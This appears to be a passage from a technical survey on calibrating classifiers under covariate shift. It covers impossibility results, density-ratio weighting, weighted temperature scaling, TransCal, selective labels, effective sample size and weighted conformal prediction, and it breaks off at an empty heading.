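Gupta and colleagues remark, without proof, that covariate shift is "hopeless" if the density ratio is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved. They mean that no guarantee of calibration can then hold for every distribution. The two worlds of Theorem 2 provide a proof for the extreme case in which the domains share no inputs.

Suppose an algorithm sees the same two samples as before and returns a predictor that reports a probability p(x) of label 1. In the world where all target labels are 1, the frequency of label 1 is 1 at every reported value. The calibration error is therefore the average of 1 − p(x) over target inputs. In the world where all target labels are 0, it is the average of p(x). Hence

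calibration error in the first world + calibration error in the second world = 1

and at least one of the two is 1/2 or more. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm works, how much data it has, or whether it makes random choices. No algorithm can guarantee less than 1/2, and reporting p(x) = 0.5 for every input achieves exactly 1/2 in both worlds. The worlds of Theorem 1 give the same result, because their target labels are also all 1 or all 0.

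Calibration checks that rely on reweighting can also fail in these worlds. In the version with the grid above 0.9, a predictor that assigns probability 1 to label 1 on all inputs there appears perfectly calibrated, because the reweighted source data contain only examples with label 1. The predictor is perfectly calibrated in one world, but its calibration error is 1 in the other.

The calculation is slightly different for confidence in a predicted label, because the algorithm chooses the labels as well as the confidences. In a task with two labels, consider the target inputs that receive confidence s, and let a be the share of them that the predictor labels 1. The accuracy at this confidence is a in the first world and 1 − a in the second. The calibration errors at s are therefore |a − s| and |1 − a − s|, which sum to at least |1 − 2s| by the triangle inequality.

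At confidence 0.9, the sum is at least 0.8, so one of the errors is at least 0.4:

| Share of predictions that are label 1 | Error if all target labels are 1 | Error if all target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 |

Averaging over all confidence levels bounds the predictor's overall calibration error. Confidence in the more likely of two labels is at least 0.5, so in one of the worlds the calibration error is at least the mean confidence minus 0.5. For a predictor that is 95% confident on average, that is an error of at least 0.45.

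Small divergence and small joint error together suffice for adaptation, and in a crude way they also suffice for calibration. An algorithm can minimise the source error and then report confidence 1 for every prediction. Its calibration error then equals its target error, which is small by the 2006 bound. But these conditions do not guarantee that a predictor already calibrated on the source will stay calibrated on the target. In the grid world where all labels are 0, a predictor could give label 0 to every point, with confidence 1 on odd points and 0.5 on even ones. It would be perfectly calibrated on the source and have a calibration error of 0.5 on the target, although λ is 0 and the divergence is tiny.

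A small λ is also a strong assumption, because λ includes unavoidable error. If even the best prediction is wrong 20% of the time at every input, λ is at least 0.4 and the bound guarantees little. Calibration matters most in such tasks, where the input does not determine the label.

Even with overlap, a finite dataset may not be enough to distinguish a calibrated predictor from a badly miscalibrated one. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove this for forecasters that report a probability distribution over a numerical outcome. Suppose a test uses a dataset to decide whether to accept a forecaster. Now imagine a world in which the outcome for each input was drawn once, in advance, and then fixed. If no input ever occurs twice, a dataset from the original world has the same distribution as one from a randomly chosen fixed world. The forecaster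 must therefore pass the test at least as often in some fixed world as in the original.

In that world, each outcome lies above or below the forecast median. This splits the inputs into two groups, at least one of which contains half or more of the inputs. Within that group, the forecaster errs in the same direction every time. A target containing only this group has a density ratio of at most 2, so even a mild shift can make a forecaster that passed the test badly miscalibrated. The proof requires a forecaster that makes no random choices.

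### Why random guesses escape the theorem

The bound |1 − 2s| is zero at s = 0.5, and the coin-flip predictor mentioned earlier reaches zero calibration error there. More generally, with k possible labels, a predictor can choose one uniformly at random and report confidence 1/k. The guess is correct with probability 1/k whatever the true label is, so the predictor is calibrated in every domain, including domains where the label probabilities have changed.

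It achieves this by ignoring the input. Its accuracy is 1/k everywhere, and its confidence cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. An impossibility theorem for calibrated confidence must therefore exclude it, for example by requiring confidences above 1/k or fixing the predicted labels.

The guesses must be random. A fixed rule that assigns label 1 to half of the target inputs and label 0 to the other half, with confidence 0.5, is calibrated in both worlds of Theorem 2. But covariate shift also allows a third world, in which every target label is the opposite of the rule's prediction, so accuracy is 0 and the calibration error is 0.5. Fair coin flips made after the labels are fixed avoid this failure, because each guess matches its label with probability 0.5.

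The exception also applies only to the pooled form of top-label calibration. It fails under Gupta and Ramdas's stricter definition, which requires accuracy to match confidence separately for each predicted label. In the world where all target labels are 1, a guess of 1 is always right and a guess of 0 is always wrong, so a confidence of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in both cases. Calibration of a class probability has no exception either, because every predictor's errors in the two possible worlds add up to 1.

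A constant forecast equal to the source domain's overall rate of label 1 is calibrated on the target domain only if the target has the same rate. In Theorem 2, the source rate is 0, but the target rate may be 1.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar workaround for numerical forecasts. Their forecaster predicts a bell curve with an enormous spread and randomly shifts its centre by a comparable distance. The true value is negligible compared with the spread, so whatever it is, it falls below the forecast's 90% quantile about 90% of the time. The forecaster is calibrated at every input but useless, so they train their randomised forecasters to be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that the forecasts should concentrate near the true value.

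### All classifiers or one fixed predictor

Garg and colleagues studied how to estimate a given classifier's accuracy on the target domain, which is closer to calibration than learning a new classifier is. They proved in Proposition 1, described earlier, that this accuracy is identifiable if and only if the label probabilities on the target are identifiable.

Knowing the label probabilities is enough to compute the accuracy of any classifier. Conversely, suppose that two sets of label probabilities fit all the observations and assumptions but differ on some target inputs. A classifier can predict label 0 wherever the first set gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and label 1 wherever the first set gives it a lower probability. This classifier has a higher error under the first set than under the second, so the observations do not determine its accuracy.

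The same construction works for calibration. One of the two regions just described has positive probability in the target. If a predictor chooses label 1 with confidence 0.8 on that region and uses that confidence only there, its accuracy at 0.8, and so its calibration curve, differs between the two sets of label probabilities. The calibration curves of all predictors are therefore identifiable only if the label probabilities are.

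Both proofs use a classifier or predictor chosen to suit the two candidate sets, so they do not show that a particular predictor's calibration is unidentifiable whenever the label probabilities are. A calibration curve depends only on average accuracy over inputs with the same confidence. Suppose half of a predictor's target inputs at confidence 0.8 are of type C1 and half are of type C2, and we know that its accuracy is 1 on one type and 0.6 on the other, but not which is which. The label probabilities are then unidentified, but the predictor's accuracy at confidence 0.8 is 0.8 in either case.

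An assumption that fixes those averages could therefore be weaker than one that fixes every label probability. Covariate shift alone does not fix the averages, because it places no constraint on c(x) for inputs outside the source. If a predictor's labels are fixed and its level set includes some of these inputs, its accuracy at that level is unidentified.

Garg and colleagues also derive the corollary that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. In their example, source inputs with label 0 follow one bell curve and those with label 1 follow another. The target inputs come from the same two curves mixed in different proportions. Such data fit label shift and covariate shift equally well.

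Suppose the curves have centres at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The source mixes them equally, and the target draws 90% of its inputs from the curve at −1. Under label shift, 10% of the target labels are 1, so a classifier that always predicts 0 has a target error of 10%. Under covariate shift, its error is about 28%. Any method that returns one number for these data is wrong in at least one case. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the method they propose for practical use, which estimates a classifier's accuracy from a threshold on its confidence.

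They state that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. A classifier that predicts 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones has an error of about 16% in both cases, because the example is symmetric. Calibration can differ even when the errors are equal. Suppose a predictor reports the true source probability of label 1 at each input. Under covariate shift, it is perfectly calibrated on the target. Under label shift, the odds of label 1 at every input are a ninth of their source value, so only about 31% of inputs with a reported probability of 0.8 have label 1.

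### Representations chosen from source data alone

A possible way around these results is to change the predictor's input. Many methods learn a *representation*, a summary of the original input meant to keep what matters for the label and drop what is specific to one domain. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, study how well such methods can do with data from only the source domain. They assume unlimited source data, so their negative result does not come from small samples.

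They compare a learned representation with a constant one, which maps every input to the same value. A predictor that uses the constant representation can only give the source's most common label. They prove that if the learned representation does better than the constant one on some target outside the source's support, it does worse on infinitely many other targets.

The proof for ordinary classification error starts with an input x outside the source on which the learned predictor departs from the most common label. Such an input must exist if the learned representation is useful on some target. We can then construct a new target that consists of x 95% of the time and ordinary source inputs the other 5%, and give x the most common label. Covariate shift permits this label because the source has no information about x. If the representation is deterministic, the learned predictor is wrong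 on this target at least 95% of the time, while a constant predictor that always chooses the most common label is wrong at most 5% of the time. Replacing 95% with any higher figure gives another bad target.

The comparison extends to calibration error. Suppose the most common label makes up 60% of the source, so the constant predictor always predicts it with confidence 0.6, while the learned predictor predicts a different label at x with confidence 0.9. If the target consists almost entirely of x, and x has the most common source label, the calibration errors are close to 0.4 for the constant predictor and 0.9 for the learned one. If x instead has the label the learned predictor chose, the errors are close to 0.6 and 0.1. Both targets are equally consistent with the source data, so we cannot tell from the source data which predictor will be better calibrated.

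Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may explain why methods that learn representations for unseen domains had not consistently beaten ordinary training on standard benchmarks. They also show that a representation that works in their setting must preserve the information needed to predict the label, and its values must cover the same range in every domain. A target input may be new, but its representation must also occur in the source. Whether this condition holds depends on the target, so source data alone cannot establish it.

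## What does unlabelled target data settle?

Unlabelled target data are often easy to get. A hospital about to adopt the pneumonia classifier already has X-rays of its own patients, even if nobody has checked the diagnoses. If covariate shift and overlap both hold, unlimited unlabelled inputs from the target and unlimited labelled data from the source determine the target calibration curve exactly. Without overlap, they may determine it only to within an interval.

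### The weighting formula

The target curve is a source average of c(x) weighted by the density ratio w(x), as the example of groups A and B showed. We cannot observe c(x), so let z be 1 if the prediction for a labelled source case was correct and 0 if it was not. The formula for the target accuracy at confidence t then follows in three steps:

1. The accuracy is the target probability that an input has confidence t and a correct prediction, divided by the target probability that it has confidence t.
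2. Under overlap, counting each source input w(x) times reproduces the target's mix of inputs. The denominator is therefore the source average of w(x) over the level set, up to a constant factor.
3. Under covariate shift, a prediction for input x is correct with the same probability in both domains. Counting each labelled source case w(x) times therefore also reproduces the target's mix of correct and incorrect predictions. The numerator is the source average of w(x) × z, up to the same factor.

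The factor cancels, which leaves

target accuracy at t = (source average of w(x) × z) / (source average of w(x))

with both averages over source cases at confidence t. The weights come from unlabelled inputs in the two domains, and z comes from source labels, so the formula needs no target labels.

In the target with 90% from group B, the weights are 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B. Each group makes up half of the source level set, so the formula gives

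(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 0.68

which matches the accuracy calculated earlier from the mix of groups. Only the relative weights matter. If confidence 0.80 were twice as common in the target, the weights would be 0.4 and 3.6, and the answer would still be 0.68.

Estimating c(x) from source labels and averaging it over the unlabelled target inputs gives the same number, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68. This method avoids density ratios but requires a good estimate of c(x) for every kind of input in the target.

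### What stays open without overlap

In the earlier target example, half of the level set comes from group C, which is absent from the source, and A and B share the rest equally. If confidence 0.80 is equally common in both domains, w(x) is 0.5 for both A and B, and the formula returns 0.80, which is the accuracy on A and B alone. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes the same problem for weighted estimates of target error.

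The unsupported share u of the target level set can be calculated from the average weight over the source level set. In this example the average is 0.5, whereas full overlap would make it 1. In general, dividing the average by the ratio of the confidence's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source gives 1 − u. Unlimited unlabelled data therefore determine u, and the weighting formula gives the accuracy a on the supported inputs. These two values fix the interval found earlier, from (1 − u) × a to (1 − u) × a + u.

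This kind of interval also arises in economics and statistics when outcomes are missing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) bounds the average outcome that would result if everyone received a treatment. It combines the observed average among people who received the treatment with the lowest or highest possible outcome for everyone else. The book calls a quantity *partially identified* when the observed distribution is compatible with more than one value of it. According to the book, the statistician William Cochran tried such worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

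For calibration, the interval can still be narrow enough to be useful. Suppose the classifier reports 0.80 and its accuracy on supported inputs is 0.68:

| Unsupported share u | Possible target accuracy | Conclusion at confidence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | Overconfident by 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.612 to 0.712 | Overconfident by at least 0.088 |
| 0.3 | 0.476 to 0.776 | Overconfident by at least 0.024 |
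| 0.5 | 0.34 to 0.84 | May be calibrated, overconfident or underconfident |

Once u reaches 0.375, the interval includes 0.80, so we can no longer rule out calibration. We could replace 0.80 with the midpoint of the interval, and the midpoint would be off by at most u/2.

Another option is to decline to answer on some inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies procedures that must either certify a rule for when to decline or refuse to certify it. The certificate promises that the rule answers at least a given share of target inputs and that its error rate on them stays below a given limit. Suppose we want answers on 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of supported input. If the source covers 80% of the target, the rule must also answer on unsupported inputs that make up 10% of the target, and it might get all of them wrong. Its worst-case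 error rate is then (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1) / 0.9, or about 16%. If the source covers 90%, the rule can decline every unsupported input and keep its error rate at 5%. No certificate is possible in this example if more than about 15% of the target is unsupported, and *Certify or Refuse* proves that thresholds of this kind do not depend on sample size.

### Which assumptions can unlabelled data check?

We can partly check overlap with unlabelled data. If we can separate fresh source and target inputs almost perfectly, the two domains probably share few inputs. Failing to separate them is weaker evidence of overlap, because the method may have missed a difference like the one between the alternating grid points. We also cannot use a finite sample to distinguish inputs with zero source probability from very rare ones.

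Unlabelled data cannot test the other assumption, that the label probabilities for each input are unchanged. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) explains why, using the case where both domains have the same distribution of inputs. Comparing the inputs suggests that performance has not changed, but the target labels could be anything. If the second hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, its X-rays will look the same as before and the weighting formula will return the same number, although the classifier's accuracy may have changed.

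Monitoring the classifier's behaviour does not solve this problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes tracking *feature attributions*, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. It also shows that changes in attributions cannot reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels when the input distribution does not change. The same is true of any statistic that depends only on a fixed classifier and unlabelled inputs.

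A different assumption can sometimes replace covariate shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance* allows the labels and a few features to change together, provided that the remaining features keep the same distribution given the labels and those few features. This covers some shifts that covariate shift excludes, but it too is an assumption about unseen labels.

### Estimating the density ratio

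In practice, we have to estimate w(x) from samples. The usual method turns this into a classification problem:

1. Draw equal numbers of source and target inputs and mark each with its domain.
2. Train a second classifier, the *discriminator*, to report the probability g(x) that input x came from the source.
3. Set w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).

Suppose we have 1,000 inputs at confidence 0.80 from each domain. Group A has 500 source inputs and 100 target inputs, so g is 500/600 and the ratio w is 100/500, or 0.2. Group B has 500 source inputs and 900 target inputs, so g is 500/1,400 and w is 900/500, or 1.8. If the samples differ in size, we multiply each ratio by the size of the source sample divided by the size of the target sample.

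The weights are accurate only if the discriminator's probabilities are, so the discriminator needs calibration too. Park and colleagues calibrate it in a separate step. Errors matter most where g(x) is small. Changing g(x) from 0.02 to 0.01, for example, raises the weight from 49 to 99.

Images have too many dimensions for the discriminator to compare them easily pixel by pixel, so Pampari and Ermon train it on features computed by a neural network. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), a study of prediction sets, reports that ratios were difficult to learn directly from inputs and that using the model's vector of scores worked better. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses ratios that have no upper limit.

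Using a simpler summary of the input makes the ratio easier to estimate but can discard information needed for the correction. Suppose, at the extreme, that the discriminator is given only the confidence. Groups A and B both have confidence 0.80, so they receive the same weight, and the formula returns the source accuracy of 0.80 instead of the target accuracy of 0.68. Weights based on a summary are safe if inputs with the same summary have the same average accuracy in both domains.

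Some methods also train the features so that the discriminator cannot tell the domains apart. This keeps the weights small, but it can hide a lack of overlap. Suppose training gives group C the same features as group A. The formula uses no labels from C, so it treats C as if its accuracy were 0.95 and returns 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.875. If C instead gets the same features as B, the formula returns 0.725.

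### Weighted temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct a network's confidence. A network computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a single number T before converting them, so a T above 1 lowers the confidence. The usual procedure picks the T that minimizes prediction loss on held-out source data.

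Two papers from 2020 introduced weighted versions of temperature scaling for covariate shift. Pampari and Ermon multiply the loss on each held-out source case by w(x). They prove that, under covariate shift and overlap, the average weighted loss on the source equals the average loss on the target. In a two-label task where every input has confidence 0.80 and comes from A or B, the weighted loss is smallest at T ≈ 1.84, which lowers the confidence to 0.68. When confidence varies across inputs, the same T still applies to all of them, so even exact weights do not guarantee calibration.

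Their first experiments used known weights. They mixed pictures from two CIFAR-10 classes in the ratio 1:4 for the source and 4:1 for the target. On the target, ordinary temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.124, the weighted version gave 0.030, and fitting T on target labels gave 0.027. Changing the class proportions produces label shift, which resembles covariate shift here only because a picture nearly determines its class.

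Estimated weights gave less consistent results. Pampari and Ermon tested twelve source-target pairs from Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Weighting improved temperature scaling in only six pairs. With Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs, weighting lowered ECE in eleven pairs and left it unchanged in the other. When they added noise to known weights, the weighted method could do worse than no calibration.

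Park and colleagues developed their method from an upper bound on the squared calibration error on the target. The bound adds a penalty for the discriminator's errors to the squared prediction error on the source, where each case is weighted by its estimated density ratio plus one half. The penalty includes a factor of (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible density ratio, so the factor is 10,000 if U is 9. The prediction error includes the unavoidable randomness of the labels, so the bound can be large even for a calibrated classifier. The bound is useful to minimise, but it does not certify that the calibration error is small.

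They tested the weights alone and in combination with features trained to look alike in the two domains. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and the last pair consists of camera pictures and Amazon product pictures of office objects. The table gives the ECE on the target:

| Source → target | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and aligned features |
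|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

The weights alone greatly improved calibration in the first case but worsened it in the second and third. For MNIST to SVHN, the results also varied widely over ten runs on the same data. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to the discriminator. They report that most source examples received weights close to zero, so the correction depended on a few relevant examples whose weights changed from run to run.

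In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) tried to make the weights more stable. They had noticed that networks trained with domain adaptation were more accurate on the target than networks trained only on the source, but worse calibrated. Their method, TransCal, makes two changes to a weighted estimate of ECE and chooses the temperature that minimises the result.

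The first change raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest weights. For groups A and B, the weighted accuracy is 0.68 at λ = 1, 0.725 at λ = 0.5, and 0.80, the source accuracy, at λ = 0. Shrinking the weights limits the error from bad weight estimates, but makes the result less accurate if the estimates were good. TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together to minimize the estimated error, but the smallest estimate is not necessarily the most accurate.

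The second change uses *control variates*, quantities whose true average is known. The density ratio should average 1 over the source, though only approximately after the first change. If the weights in a sample average 1.1, and cases with larger weights tend to add more to the estimated error, the estimate is probably too high and TransCal lowers it. A second correction does the same using the classifier's accuracy on the source, which should equal its mean confidence there if the classifier is calibrated on the source.

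On nine Office-Home pairs, TransCal reduced the average ECE from 26.8% to 13.5%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary temperature scaling and 6.2% for temperature scaling with target labels. Park and colleagues' method averaged 19.8% in the same test, so weighting without TransCal's changes did worse than no weighting. TransCal's average rose to 18.6% without the control variates. Wang and colleagues also tested TransCal on Amazon reviews, where a classifier trained on reviews of one type of product classified reviews of another. The average ECE there was 9.2% with ordinary temperature scaling and 5.9% with TransCal.

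### A guarantee for weighted bins

None of these experiments comes with a guarantee about the target. Gupta and colleagues prove one for problems with two labels, using bins instead of a temperature. Their method sorts source cases into B bins by score and uses the weighting formula to estimate the frequency of label 1 in each bin. It then reports that frequency for every target input in the bin.

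Their Theorem 7 assumes that we know w(x) exactly and that it always lies between two positive numbers L and U. With probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is then at most

constant × (U/L)² × √(B × ln(6B/α) / (2n))

where n is the number of labelled source cases, provided that n is large enough and the bins hold similar numbers of source cases. The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds however the labels depend on the inputs. As n grows, the error shrinks to zero. For groups A and B, U/L is 9, so the factor in front of the square root is 81 times the constant. The requirement that L is positive is stronger than overlap, because it also means that every source input must occur in the target.

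The binned predictor still becomes calibrated in the limit when the ratios w(x) used as weights are estimated, provided the largest error in the estimates shrinks to zero as the unlabelled samples grow. Gupta and colleagues stress that the difficulty then lies in estimating w(x), which requires assumptions about the two input distributions.

They also prove that temperature scaling cannot have a distribution-free guarantee of this kind, even without a shift. Temperature scaling maps different scores to different probabilities, so if scores vary continuously, almost no two cases share a value, and the data cannot be used to estimate how often predictions at one exact value are correct. Binning avoids this by giving many cases the same probability, but its predictions are coarser, and the bins have to be recalculated with new weights for each new target.

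### The expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues avoid density ratios by taking the second route, which averages estimated probabilities over target inputs. The loss measures how far a classifier is from meeting their expectation consistency condition. For top-label calibration, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Freeze the main part of the network and train an additional output on source labels to estimate c(x), the probability that the predicted label is correct.
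2. Sort source and target inputs into bins by confidence.
3. In each bin, average the estimates over the source inputs and over the target inputs, and take the absolute difference.
4. Average these differences over the bins, weighted by each bin's share of target inputs.

For groups A and B at confidence 0.80, correct estimates would average 0.80 on the source and 0.68 on the target, so the loss is 0.12. Training adds this loss to the usual prediction loss. One way to reduce the added loss is to give A and B different confidences, so that a change in the mix of groups no longer changes the accuracy at either confidence level.

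To make the loss usable in training, the method assigns each input partly to several bins, because a network cannot learn from a sharp boundary between bins. It also keeps running averages across batches, because the two averages in a bin can differ by chance in the small batches used for training, even if the full averages agree.

Dong and colleagues tested the loss on digits, on the PACS collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and on a shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches. For digits and PACS, they held out one domain as the target and merged the others into the source. The table gives a selection of the target ECE figures, each averaged over ten runs:

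| Target and network | No calibration | TransCal | Best other method tested | Expectation consistency loss | Calibration with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 63.7% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| SVHN, DenseNet-40 | 80.8% | 72.9% | 42.0% | 38.4% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8% | 32.7% | 15.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| PACS cartoons, DenseNet-121 | 18.4% | 11.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

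The loss gave the lowest calibration error in most of the tests and changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On the PACS cartoons, it did as well as calibration with target labels. On SVHN, where the sources contain only handwritten digits, a large gap remained.

The estimate of c(x) comes only from source labels. For inputs that the source never produces, the additional output extrapolates, and the loss cannot be used to detect its mistakes. If the output for group C is 0.80, then in the target where half of the level set comes from C, the average estimate is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.80, the same as on the source. The loss is zero, although the true accuracy may be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on the sampling error of the loss, but their proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct.

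Few sketches are likely to have close matches among photographs, so the improvement on sketches probably depended on extrapolation that happened to work fairly well. This is useful evidence about these networks and pictures, but the estimates' reliability did not come from overlap.

### Source labels that are missing for some inputs

So far, every source case has had a label. In many settings, though, an earlier decision determines which cases get one. A bank learns whether a loan is repaid only if it approved the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) show how to identify a predictor's average target loss when such *selective labels* occur together with covariate shift.

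They add two assumptions to covariate shift and a bounded density ratio. Among source cases with the same input x, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to what the label is. Every source input x must also have a nonzero probability π(x) of having a label. The correct weight for a labelled case is then w(x) / π(x). Their result covers any loss that depends on the prediction and the label, so it applies to accuracy at a given confidence.

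Suppose the source hospital confirms the diagnosis for 80% of patients in group A but only 20% of those in group B. Labelled cases at confidence 0.80 are then 80% A and 20% B, and their accuracy is 0.89. Weighting them by w(x) alone gives about 0.74. The combined weights are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for A and 1.8 / 0.2 = 9 for B, which give

(0.8 × 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 9 × 0.65) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9) = 0.68

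If the hospital never confirmed a diagnosis in group B, its source data would contain no information about accuracy there. B would then be in the same position as group C, even though the hospital had plenty of X-rays from B.

Ulichney and Coston estimate the target average loss by predicting the loss for each target input from labelled source cases, then using weighted source cases to correct errors in those predictions. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the estimated losses and the estimated weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

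They tested the estimator on intensive-care records from several US hospitals, using a predictor trained at one hospital and evaluated at others. In the first test, they simulated the outcomes and the missing labels so they knew the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the training hospital. Methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for selective labels could have large errors. In a second test with real laboratory results, the estimators sometimes disagreed, but the true error was unknown because many patients had never had the laboratory work done.

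Ulichney and Coston note that the observable data can partly show whether every kind of source input has a chance of getting a label. The same data cannot directly show whether the label probabilities are the same in both domains, or whether labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In further simulations that violated either of the last two assumptions, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew.

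## How much data does it take when the answer is identifiable?

Under covariate shift with overlap, the weighting formula gives the exact target accuracy only with unlimited data. A finite sample gives an estimate, and its precision depends on how much the weights vary. For the target that is 90% group B, each labelled case from A has a weight of 0.2 and each from B has 1.8, so the half of the labelled sample that comes from A contributes very little.

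The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is roughly the number of labelled target cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 500 cases from each group, this is

(500 × 0.2 + 500 × 1.8)² / (500 × 0.04 + 500 × 3.24) = 1,000,000 / 1,640 ≈ 610

or about 0.61 of the labelled sample. The approximation works well here. The weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 0.019, and so would the plain accuracy on 610 labelled target cases.

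In large samples, the fraction that remains is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two input distributions. This divergence is the variance of the density ratio w(x) under the source distribution, which equals the source average of w(x)² minus 1. In this example, χ² is 0.64.

### Rare source inputs with large weights

Suppose instead that, among cases at confidence 0.80, group B makes up only 0.1% of the source but half of the target. The accuracies are still 0.95 in A and 0.65 in B, so the target accuracy is 0.80. The weight is now 500 for B and about 0.5 for A, so 1,000 labelled source cases are worth about four target cases.

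A sample of 1,000 contains one case from B on average. If the cases from A have their expected accuracy, the possible estimates are:

| Cases from B in the sample | Probability | Estimated target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.95 |
| One, predicted correctly | 24% | 0.975 |
| One, predicted wrongly | 13% | 0.475 |
| Two or more | 26% | Depends on a handful of cases |

If the sample contains no cases from B, every weight is the same, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000. This is the highest value it can give, even though the estimate has missed half of the target. The weights average about 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but they would also average about 0.5 if B were entirely absent from the source.

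Collecting more source data eventually helps. A standard error of 0.025 requires about 90 cases from B, and hence about 90,000 labelled source cases. About 260 labelled target cases would give the same precision. Even a better formula would require most of those 90,000 source cases, because only the cases from B provide information about the accuracy in B.

The alternating grid of Ben-David and colleagues can be modified to resemble the hospital that sees one adult in every billion cases. Moving one billionth of the source probability onto the target points creates overlap, but a million source cases would still have only a 0.1% chance of including any target point, and their effective sample size would be 0.001.

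The impossibility proof for calibration still works with almost no change. The source samples from the two possible worlds can now differ, but only when they include a target point. The expected calibration errors in the two worlds, which added up to 1 before, therefore add up to at least 0.999, so one of them is at least 0.4995.

### The chi-squared cost of a shift

*Conformal prediction* builds prediction sets with a chosen coverage. It scores how badly each possible label fits an input. For 90% coverage, it finds the cutoff below which about 90% of the true labels' scores fall on held-out labelled cases, then includes every label whose score for a new input is below that cutoff. Under covariate shift, the weighted version gives each held-out case weight w(x) when setting the cutoff.

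Coverage is a weaker requirement than confidence calibration because it fixes only one frequency, averaged over all target inputs, at a level we choose in advance. Calibration requires the classifier's accuracy to match its confidence at every confidence it reports. For example, if a method's prediction sets contain the true label for all inputs in one half of the target and for 80% in the other half, the method has 90% coverage overall, although neither half does.

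Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, proves that a shift divides the useful number of labelled cases by 1 + χ². With m held-out cases, the coverage error of the weighted method is at most of order

√((1 + χ²) / m)

up to a logarithmic factor, if we know the density ratio and it has an upper limit. Keeping the same error therefore takes 1 + χ² times as many cases, while the error for a fixed sample grows only by the square root of that factor.

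The matching lower bound uses a source and target with two possible inputs. For any value of χ² and any large enough m, every rule that picks a cutoff from the source cases has an error of this order for some relationship between inputs and labels, even if the rule uses the exact weights. Pournaderi credits Isaev and colleagues with an earlier proof that this is the *minimax* rate, meaning the best worst-case error any rule can achieve. Because the bound describes the hardest problems, the error can be smaller for a particular score.

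The cost rises quickly with the size of the shift. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the target moves its centre by μ, then 1 + χ² equals e^(μ²):

| Distance between centres | 1 + χ² | Useful cases out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 2.5 | 518 | 19 |

The factors also multiply across independent features. One feature with weights of 0.2 and 1.8 increases the data needed by a factor of 1.64, but ten such features increase it by a factor of about 141, even though each shift is mild and overlap holds throughout.

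The weighted method returns larger sets when useful data is scarce. It reserves part of the total weight for the new input. For 90% coverage, the set includes every possible answer if that part exceeds 10%. When the held-out weights sum to 500, this happens for any input with a weight above about 56. In one of Pournaderi's simulations of numerical prediction, with 500 held-out cases and a χ² of about 500, the method returned the whole number line for 38% of test inputs.

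Weighting may require more data than necessary. Suppose the outcome depends only on one feature, but the shift affects only another. Weighting by both features reduces the effective sample, although dropping the shifted feature would make weighting unnecessary. Pournaderi's method computes weights from a compressed version of the input to reduce this loss. In the simulation, compressing the input to one number reduced the share of infinite sets from 38% to 8%, with average coverage of 92.3%.

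The compression is safe only if it keeps the information that matters for the outcome, as the earlier example of confidence-only weights suggested. Otherwise, part of the covariate shift becomes a change in the outcome's distribution given the compressed input. Pournaderi calls the average size of this change *leakage* and proves that coverage falls below its intended level by at most that amount.

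### How fast can we learn c(x)?

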